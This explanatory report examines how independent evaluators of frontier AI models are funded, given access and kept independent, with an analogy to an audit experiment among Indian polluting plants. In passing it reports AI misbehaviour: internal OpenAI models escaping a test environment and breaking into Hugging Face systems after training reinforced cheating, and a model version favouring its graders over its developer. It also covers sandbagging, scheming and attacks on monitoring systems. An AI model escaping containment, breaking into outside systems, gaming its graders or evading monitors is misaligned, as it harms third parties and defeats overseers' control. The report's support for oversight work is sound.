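# Brokers between AI developers and independent evaluators

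## Outside evaluators of AI models and what they need from developers

The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models before releasing them. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for tendencies such as deceiving the people in charge. They report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, found that developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves and outside organisations did the rest. An outsider needs a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model or the way the company guards and uses its models. Researchers have therefore proposed brokers, third parties that would take over some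 of the decisions that developers now make about their own examiners.

### The parties

An evaluator here is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Many evaluators specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donation-funded non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its overseers. SecureBio measures whether models know virology that could help someone make a pathogen, and Irregular tests models' hacking skills. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is one of the groups that have proposed methods for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock,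 Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in detail.

Large consultancies have begun to join the outside evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture set up a full-service evaluation practice in 2026, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

Governments also run institutes that test advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release. Such institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes private evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

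### Tests, reviews and audits

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) offers more precise definitions. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Verification is checking whether a particular claim is true. Assessment covers evaluation, verification or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, often against a stated standard. In practice, outsiders do three kinds of work, and each requires something different from the developer.

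An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Above all, the evaluator needs a working copy of the model or a connection to one.

A review of a risk report examines the developer's own argument that its model is safe enough. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion, so it needs documents and answers more than access to the model. METR published a review of this kind in March 2026, on Anthropic's report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI chose a similar approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. A malicious user might retrain such a model into something dangerous, and testing for this took large experiments that few outsiders could run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)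 describes how the company ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

An audit of the whole company also covers computer security, the staff's own use of unreleased models, and how managers decide to release a model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them, which the paper loosely estimates would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, for perhaps $1 million or more. The highest level is meant to withstand deliberate deception, and nobody can yet carry it out. Brundage and colleagues count one of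 METR's earlier reviews of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level, so the difference between a review and an audit is one of degree.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that writers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, conflate two very different jobs: producing new facts, as a hacker hired to attack a company's systems does, and weighing existing evidence. The jobs require different skills, and he doubts that one organisation needs to do both. He also suspects that when the risks become serious, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest. If he is right, an evaluator's judgement will depend largely on what the developer discloses, and access to records and staff will matter at least as much as access to the model.

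### The case for outsiders, and developers' caution

In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged self-assessment by developers unlikely to be sufficient, since companies may be more lenient with themselves than an outsider would be. It granted that companies have better access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Kalkar's, made the same complaint about self-assessment in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

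Brundage and colleagues identify two problems when developers test their own models. The first is ignorance, since a close-knit team can fail to imagine how others will misuse its product, or talk itself out of its doubts. The second is incentive. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also loses money and market position by holding it back, and its safety staff may feel pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. There is some evidence that outside evaluators help. The British and American institutes found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. The developers had not caught these problems themselves, though they might have caught some of them eventually.

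Business groups told NTIA that companies would write less candid self-assessments if they had to publish them. This seems a plausible argument against compulsory publication, but it doesn't rule out letting an outsider read the candid version in confidence.

Developers have other reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that evaluators may mishandle secrets, that few organisations can do the work well, that their methods vary so much that results are hard to compare, and that thorough testing takes time and computing power. It favours giving assessors only the information they need. Some of these worries are justified. In one incident that OpenAI describes, Irregular was running hacking exercises in an environment that should have been isolated, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet.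 An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry one company's ideas to another.

Charnock and colleagues add a more awkward reason: outsiders working inside a company may uncover improprieties that damage its reputation or expose it to legal action. For the public, finding such improprieties is a large part of the purpose of letting outsiders in. The companies' published safety policies let them decide how to balance these interests. Anthropic's provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

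### How an outsider comes to evaluate

Evaluators reach a model by invitation, by commission or without asking anyone.

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that works by invitation and without pay. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. An invited evaluator usually has considerable say over the question it studies. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended testing by outside teams using their own methods. But the developer decides whom to invite, which version of the model to supply and what else to show, and its release schedule sets the deadline. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of very short turnaround times, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank paper, argues that Apollo Research, METR and even CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

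A developer that pays for an evaluation can specify the question in the contract, along with the access and the deadline. OpenAI, for example, set the question when it asked specialists to test a model on biological scenarios of their own and score how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice. The company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It makes no payment conditional on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not enough, because an evaluator may still believe that the next contract depends on a favorable result.

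Evaluators who work without a developer's invitation have the most freedom but the least access. They choose their own questions and take as long as they like. CAISI needed no permission to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. With closed models, uninvited evaluators get only the access any customer gets, and only after release, which is too late to influence the decision to release. They can't test models that a company keeps for internal use. They must also decide how to judge a developer that discloses little. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety, at first marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible. But giving Google the benefit of the doubt would have rewarded the company for withholding information.

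### Money, access, information and freedom to publish

An outside evaluator needs money for staff and computing, access to the model or system, information about how the developer built, tested and protected it, and freedom to publish the findings. Developers can supply or withhold all four, although donations and government grants make evaluators less dependent on them for money. Philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

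Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can plan and carry out a cyberattack.

If the developer supplies only the version of the model with its safeguards on, the model may refuse, and the evaluator learns about the safeguards rather than the underlying ability. OpenAI has given some testers versions both with and without safeguards. If the developer withholds the model's written reasoning, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model failed or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Results also depend on the software around the model, called its "harness". OpenAI notes that a model may finish a long task with a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, yet never finish it with a simpler one, which may be all an evaluator on a small budget has. In all these cases, the evaluator could truthfully report that it found no evidence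 of a dangerous ability, even if the model had it. If the evaluator did find evidence but had agreed to publish nothing without the developer's approval, the public might never read about it.

Evaluators have run into the same limits in practice. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators spent six days on site but could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They could study traces of what the agents had done, but they could not rerun that model under changed conditions. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was even more constrained. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes it as informal pilots and research collaborations,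 all under non-disclosure agreements, with too little access for a proper evaluation and no right to share METR's findings outside the companies. The post says that nobody should describe METR as having "audited" either model.

### What independence means

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another. Financial independence means that its income does not depend on the developer's favour. Other professions sometimes set a threshold of 10% or 15% for the share of a firm's annual fees that comes from one client, but Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may struggle to stay below it because frontier AI has so few clients. Operational independence means control over one's own methods, scope and timetable. Refusing payment does not secure it, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to grant access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)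 cites a warning that the conditions of outside assessment can favour quick, quantitative tests over slower studies of how people and AI systems affect one another.

Personal independence depends on an individual evaluator's shareholdings, last job and hopes for the next one. Many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. They would let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them, because a total ban might leave too few qualified people.

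Intellectual independence is the hardest kind to define. Evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same circles and share ideas about which dangers matter, and Kalkar and colleagues repeat a warning that this could produce a "monoculture". An evaluator with no financial tie to developers might then look only for the dangers that developers already had in mind, so changing who pays for evaluations would do little to solve the problem. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators can have views about AI, but ask them not to let those views determine the finding in advance.

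### What a broker could do

A broker is a third party that arranges access, selection, payment or terms between an evaluator and a developer. It might be a public agency, a fund or a non-profit organisation, and it need not test anything itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford proposal, recommends "brokering relationships" between evaluators and AI companies. A broker could take on five jobs.

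A broker could select the evaluator, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient one. It could pay the evaluator, even if the money originally came from developers; Brundage and colleagues want payment to come from a source other than the audited company at their third level of assurance. It could also negotiate access, so that a small non-profit does not have to bargain alone with a very large company. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator writes down what it needs to see and why before testing, and an oversight body checks that the request is proportionate.

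A broker could also hold both sides' secrets. Developers want to protect model weights and trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too. One reason is that a developer who sees the test questions could train a model to answer them. At present, evaluators protect developers' secrets themselves. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), for example, describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for work on unreleased models. Finally, a broker could settle disputes, whether over a refused request for documents or over the finding itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes about access to an arbitration authority whose decisions bind both sides, and technical disagreements to a panel of other evaluators.

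One body does not have to do all of this. Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among several, and existing organisations already do parts of it. The UK's AISI, for instance, tests models and helps fund METR. But dividing the work can leave gaps. A fund could free evaluators from needing developers' money, but they would still need developers' permission if developers went on deciding who saw what.

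## How evaluators become dependent on the companies they assess

An evaluator becomes dependent on a developer when it wants future work or access that the developer can refuse, such as another contract or an early look at the next model. Individual staff members can also become dependent if they hope to work for the developer. Even if the developer threatens no one, an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a sentence in its summary or accept an explanation it would otherwise have checked. Such choices leave little trace, so researchers can usually show that an evaluator has ties to a developer, but rarely that those ties changed a finding.

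### Fees and repeat work

When an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, the pressure comes from hoping for another contract. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that pressure is. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

Fees can also influence which questions evaluators study. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of a model and the developer's response to warning signs. But Apollo doubts that anyone could sell developers these assessments as help with debugging, according to MINT Research's news digest, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Developers already look hard for failures that hurt their products, and their own engineers are better placed to find them. Outsiders are most useful on problems the company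 has least reason to examine. An evaluator that depended on fees would probably shift towards the work developers like to buy, even if all its reports were honest.

### When leniency pays

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the pull of repeat work can be. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or play it down. Let *g* be the chance that the developer hires the evaluator again after a good report, *b* the chance after a bad report, and *V* the value of the future work to the evaluator. Playing the problem down is then worth (*g* − *b*) × *V* on average. The risk is that someone later exposes the leniency. If the chance of exposure is *p*, and the evaluator would then lose business and reputation worth *L*, the expected penalty is *p* × *L*. Leniency pays when

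(*g* − *b*) × *V* > *p* × *L*

In an invented example, a developer renews an evaluator's contract 90% of the time after a good report and 50% of the time after a bad one, and the future work is worth $5 million. A lenient report raises the evaluator's expected income by 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. It also carries a 5% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $0.5 million. On average, the evaluator is $1.5 million better off if it plays down a problem. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

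| Change | Gain from leniency | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $0.5 million | Leniency pays |
| Chance of exposure rises from 5% to 20% | $2 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| Loss on exposure rises from $10 million to $40 million | $2 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| Chance of renewal after a bad report rises from 50% to 80% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Break-even |
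| Chance of renewal is the same after either report | $0 | $0.5 million | Honesty pays |

Stiffer penalties would be hard to arrange. A small evaluator doesn't have $40 million to lose, and nobody can catch a lenient report without seeing the confidential evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues want independent checks on the quality of audits and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Both would make exposure more likely. If renewal didn't depend on the finding, an evaluator would gain nothing from leniency, and even a small penalty would be enough to deter it.

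The developer could keep paying, since in this calculation its money does no harm as long as it can't be used to reward a good report. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage has raised the idea of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", and a pooled fund is one way to implement it. A long contract that the developer couldn't end over a finding would also help, at least until it was nearly due for renewal.

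The arithmetic assumes that the evaluator knows the truth and chooses to be lenient. But evidence about AI models is often ambiguous, and an evaluator who hopes for more work may read it favourably without intending to mislead anyone. Penalties do little to prevent this bias, because people don't expect to be punished for a judgement they believe is honest. *L* also includes only the evaluator's own losses, although other people bear most of the harm if a dangerous model reaches the public after a lenient report.

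The example may also be too gloomy, because a developer may want an evaluator whom others believe, and so may renew after a bad report more often than a cynic would expect. METR's recent history offers some evidence. In March 2026 it published the vulnerabilities it had found in Anthropic's monitoring system. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Five days after that announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's latest risk report. METR's best guess was also that the risk from misaligned models was low, but it found the report far from adequate for ruling misalignment out. Two weeks later it published a review of another part of the same report. OpenAI has been similarly tolerant. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of its Hugging Face incident in August, and in October,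 after a three-week exercise, they published new weaknesses they had found in its monitoring.

These are only a few cases, and the companies could fix many of the faults. A company would find it much harder to tolerate a finding that it should hold back its most valuable model.

### Free credits and revocable access

An evaluator that takes no fees can still have a lot to lose, because *V* can include access and tokens as well as money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that withdrew its tokens would therefore disrupt METR's other work as well as the assessment of its own models. Donations could replace the tokens, but not the access to unreleased models.

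Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, shows how much control a developer can have over an evaluator it doesn't pay. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and study the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test). Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues propose the opposite default, in which an evaluator gets the access it requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse.

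The two organisations also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its report on the pilot at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the next stage. This creates the same problem as repeat business, even though Transluce is unpaid. If the other figures in the example stay the same, an unpaid evaluator benefits from leniency once future access is worth more than $1.25 million to it. As a useful precaution, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Refusals that would otherwise have stayed private will then cause OpenAI some embarrassment.

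A company that controls access can limit what evaluators investigate before they begin. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident under a scope agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, which excluded how the models' behaviour had arisen during training. The investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, but they did not study the training run. OpenAI did, and it published its own account on the same day. It had found that complex cheating became more common during a run that contributed to the model responsible, and wrote that training had then reinforced the behaviour. MINT Research reports that Michael Chen, an AI adviser in the California governor's emergency services office, responded by calling for a "third-party deep dive". Nothing suggests that the investigators were lenient, but the public has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour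 arose, which may be the most important question about the incident.

Evaluators also need access for their own research. In July 2026 Apollo Research published a study that used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version favored the preferences of whatever graded its answers over the developer's 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo could make this comparison only because it had access to versions of the model that no customer can use. A research group that builds its reputation on such work has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides the access.

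Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The comparison does seem weak on the first point, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But an evaluator without formal powers can still inform the public, and a company that expelled one after promising it access would have to explain why. That protection depends on people noticing, so it works better against an open expulsion than against a slow narrowing of access.

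### Shares, jobs and friendships

An organisation can refuse every payment from developers and still employ people with a personal interest in what it finds. The clearest example is an employee who owns shares in a developer. Someone with $1 million of shares would lose $50,000 if an unfavourable report cut their value by 5%, whether or not the organisation ever worked for that developer again. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

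Broader investments give an evaluator a weaker financial interest in any one company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, and uses any gains to support its work. A critical report on one company would barely change the portfolio's value, but evidence that led governments to restrict the whole industry might change it a good deal. Epoch publishes its investment policy, so readers can take it into account.

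Hopes of a future job are harder to detect than shares, because no register records them. A developer can often offer an evaluator's staff more money and better access to models than they have now. An evaluator who is thinking of applying has an incentive to seem reasonable to the people who might hire her, even if her employer would prefer a tougher report. People also move from developers to evaluators. Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he took charge of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. Such people are worth hiring because they know where a company's weak points are likely to be, but they may also have to judge their friends' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

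Friendship can affect evaluators who own no shares in a developer and have no plans to work there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to recuse itself from its work with Anthropic under the same rule.

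The disclosure does not show that friendship has softened any METR report, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest it has not. But friendship may influence evaluators more through trust than through favours. An evaluator who knows a safety researcher to be honest and careful may accept her account of a system without testing it, even though the researcher could be wrong. Separate offices and a rule against assessing close friends would be much easier to arrange than a whole new set of experts.

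### The funders behind the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), mapped some of these ties across the industry by matching every evaluation cited in the 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Outsiders ran about 166 of the 519 evaluations, or a little over two per card.

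The same outside evaluators worked with several developers, and some had funding from a developer they helped evaluate. Funding for the evaluations came largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that it was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

A foundation that cares about AI safety will naturally support several groups in such a small field, so it is no surprise that funding is more concentrated than chance would predict. The larger concern is that several evaluators may lose money at the same time if one large funder changes its priorities.

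Developers write the system cards and decide which evaluations to cite, so their own 68% share of the evaluations describes only the work they chose to report. Tests that outsiders run after a model's release come too late for the original card. The count also gives a brief test the same weight as a long investigation. The funding map contains only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so an evaluator that reports its funding fully may appear to have more ties than one that reports nothing. The study traces funding but doesn't measure its effects. To measure bias, researchers would need to give the same model to evaluators with different funders and compare their findings.

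### Living on donations

Several evaluators have responded to these problems by refusing developers' money, but their policies differ in scope. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which prevents a developer's staff from giving what the developer could not. AVERI's policy, as MINT Research describes it, excludes cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It seems narrower than METR's because most employees are not executives.

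AVERI accepts credits for free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 it tested a Google model without compensation for the work, although Google DeepMind gives it credits. The credits are a smaller conflict than cash would be, since AVERI can't pay salaries with them. Taking them from six companies also makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them. But the companies share an interest in lighter scrutiny, and if AVERI's work displeased all six, it would have no competitor of theirs to turn to for credits.

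Epoch AI takes a more commercial approach. It accepts work from industry partners, aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, and puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give it access to data. Charging full price avoids a hidden subsidy to the partner, but it also gives Epoch revenue that it could lose. Disclosure lets readers give a finding less weight, but it doesn't help them judge how much less.

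Donations let METR turn down an assessment if the terms are bad, or study something no developer would pay for. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The money will support risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems, and studies of AI that improves itself and of what models can do on their own. The sum would cover more than a hundred audits of the simplest kind, by Brundage and colleagues' loose estimate. METR's main constraints now are probably access and skilled people.

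Other groups have been less secure. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post based on tax filings. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop in revenue probably makes Redwood's position look worse than it was, because a charity may record a grant for several years' work in the year the donor promises it. Redwood also had savings and kept working. An evaluator without savings might have had to choose between laying off its staff and accepting a developer's money on whatever terms it could get.

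Donors can also influence what evaluators study and perhaps what they find. The formula for repeat business also applies to grants, with *g* and *b* as the chances of another grant after a finding that pleases the donor and after one that does not. A donor who fears a catastrophe might be readier to renew after an alarming report, which would encourage the evaluator to exaggerate. A donor with a fortune in AI shares might prefer reassuring findings. There is little direct evidence of either effect, but an evaluator with one dominant donor should not assume it is immune. METR says it relies on a wide range of independent donors. It also receives gifts made through the donation site Every.org in unrestricted batches, so small donors who use the site can't attach conditions to their money. A donor who gives millions, however, can usually discuss how the evaluator will spend them.

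### The agreement between Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, a large commercial consultancy, to evaluate it from the inside. Under the agreement, described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, attack the models to find weaknesses, and assess their alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff. This access will let them report incidents and check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments.

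Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The $2 billion in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, is the sum of these expected investments, not Accenture's fee. The scale is new for the field. An average of $200 million a year from each company would be well above the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in half a year.

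According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluator's work. The company says that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it is paying because neither source exists yet. In its announcement, the company also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled system for funding them.

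Accenture was already a close business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture would also make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers. They also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design products around Claude for business customers. Stanciuc points out that by September 2026 Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code.

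This partnership may be a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, and it has built part of that business around Claude. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, its own consultants would have a harder time selling Claude to clients, so Accenture could lose money even if Anthropic cancelled nothing. Suppose $100 million of future business depended on good relations with Anthropic. In the earlier example, leniency would then be profitable if it raised the chance of keeping that business by just over half a percentage point.

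Accenture also has more to lose than a small evaluator if it is caught issuing a false safety report. It advises companies and governments in many industries, and a scandal could drive some of them away. If being caught would cost it $1 billion, a 5% chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of $50 million, enough to outweigh even a large gain from leniency. Anthropic also says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice and can bring that knowledge to its tests. Accenture uses Claude heavily, so it has a reason to want to know about Claude's faults, especially those that would harm Accenture or its clients, such as insecure code. That reason is weaker for dangers that would fall mostly on other people, such as help with making a biological weapon.

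In October Anthropic said that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they are evaluating. Accenture as a whole may meet this standard. Its annual revenue is tens of billions of dollars, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 1% of it, far below the 10% or 15% threshold that some professions use. But Faculty, which will lead the work, is much smaller than Accenture, its parent, and a threshold applied only to the whole firm would not reveal any dependence within Faculty. Faculty's managers could come to depend on Anthropic for budgets and promotions even if Accenture's shareholders would hardly notice the loss of the contract.

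Anthropic justifies going ahead anyway by arguing that publication alone cannot make it accountable. Some of the evidence about its safety work could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, including details of its computing and training. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence in private and publish reasoned conclusions. The company accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Waiting for an ideal funding system would leave this evidence unexamined, and a paid evaluator with deep access may well find problems that an unpaid one without access would miss.

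Anthropic is also working with METR and SecureBio, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators could reduce the harm from any one of these ties if they examine some of the same systems and publish separately. METR has no fee to lose, and Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's do. But Anthropic chose both, and either would need its consent to continue.

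## What other industries show about who pays and who chooses the examiner

Most companies that need an outside examiner choose and pay one themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, audited companies hired their auditors directly. Researchers therefore rarely have another arrangement to compare this one with, which makes it hard to test whether it biases examiners. To get a comparison, the four economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to run two audit systems side by side for two years. Credit ratings and company accounts involve far more money, but the evidence there comes mostly from scandals and their aftermath.

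### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hired its own auditor and negotiated the fee. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

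Nobody trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

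The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them textile factories. A lottery placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

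In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Towards the end of that year the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

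### What the auditors reported

The clearest results concern soot and other fine particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat checks. Auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
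| Auditors' soot readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The repeat checks did not cluster near the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the authorities had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors were writing down passing numbers to avoid the cost of measuring.

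The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the reform had worked by attracting more honest auditors. The same firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Their staff and expertise were the same in both places, so the difference must have come from the terms they worked under.

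Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system inflate the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

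The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants responded to honest reports because they were the most likely to be punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time. When a reading was less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

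### Four reforms in one

The experiment can't show how much central payment achieved, because every plant in the reformed system got all the reforms at once. There were too few plants to test each reform separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If the pool had paid auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept choosing lenient ones. If the colleges had checked readings but plants had still hired the auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won work. If fees had risen without checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. Random assignment meant that auditors' future work didn't depend on what they found, and the checks made false readings more likely to be caught.

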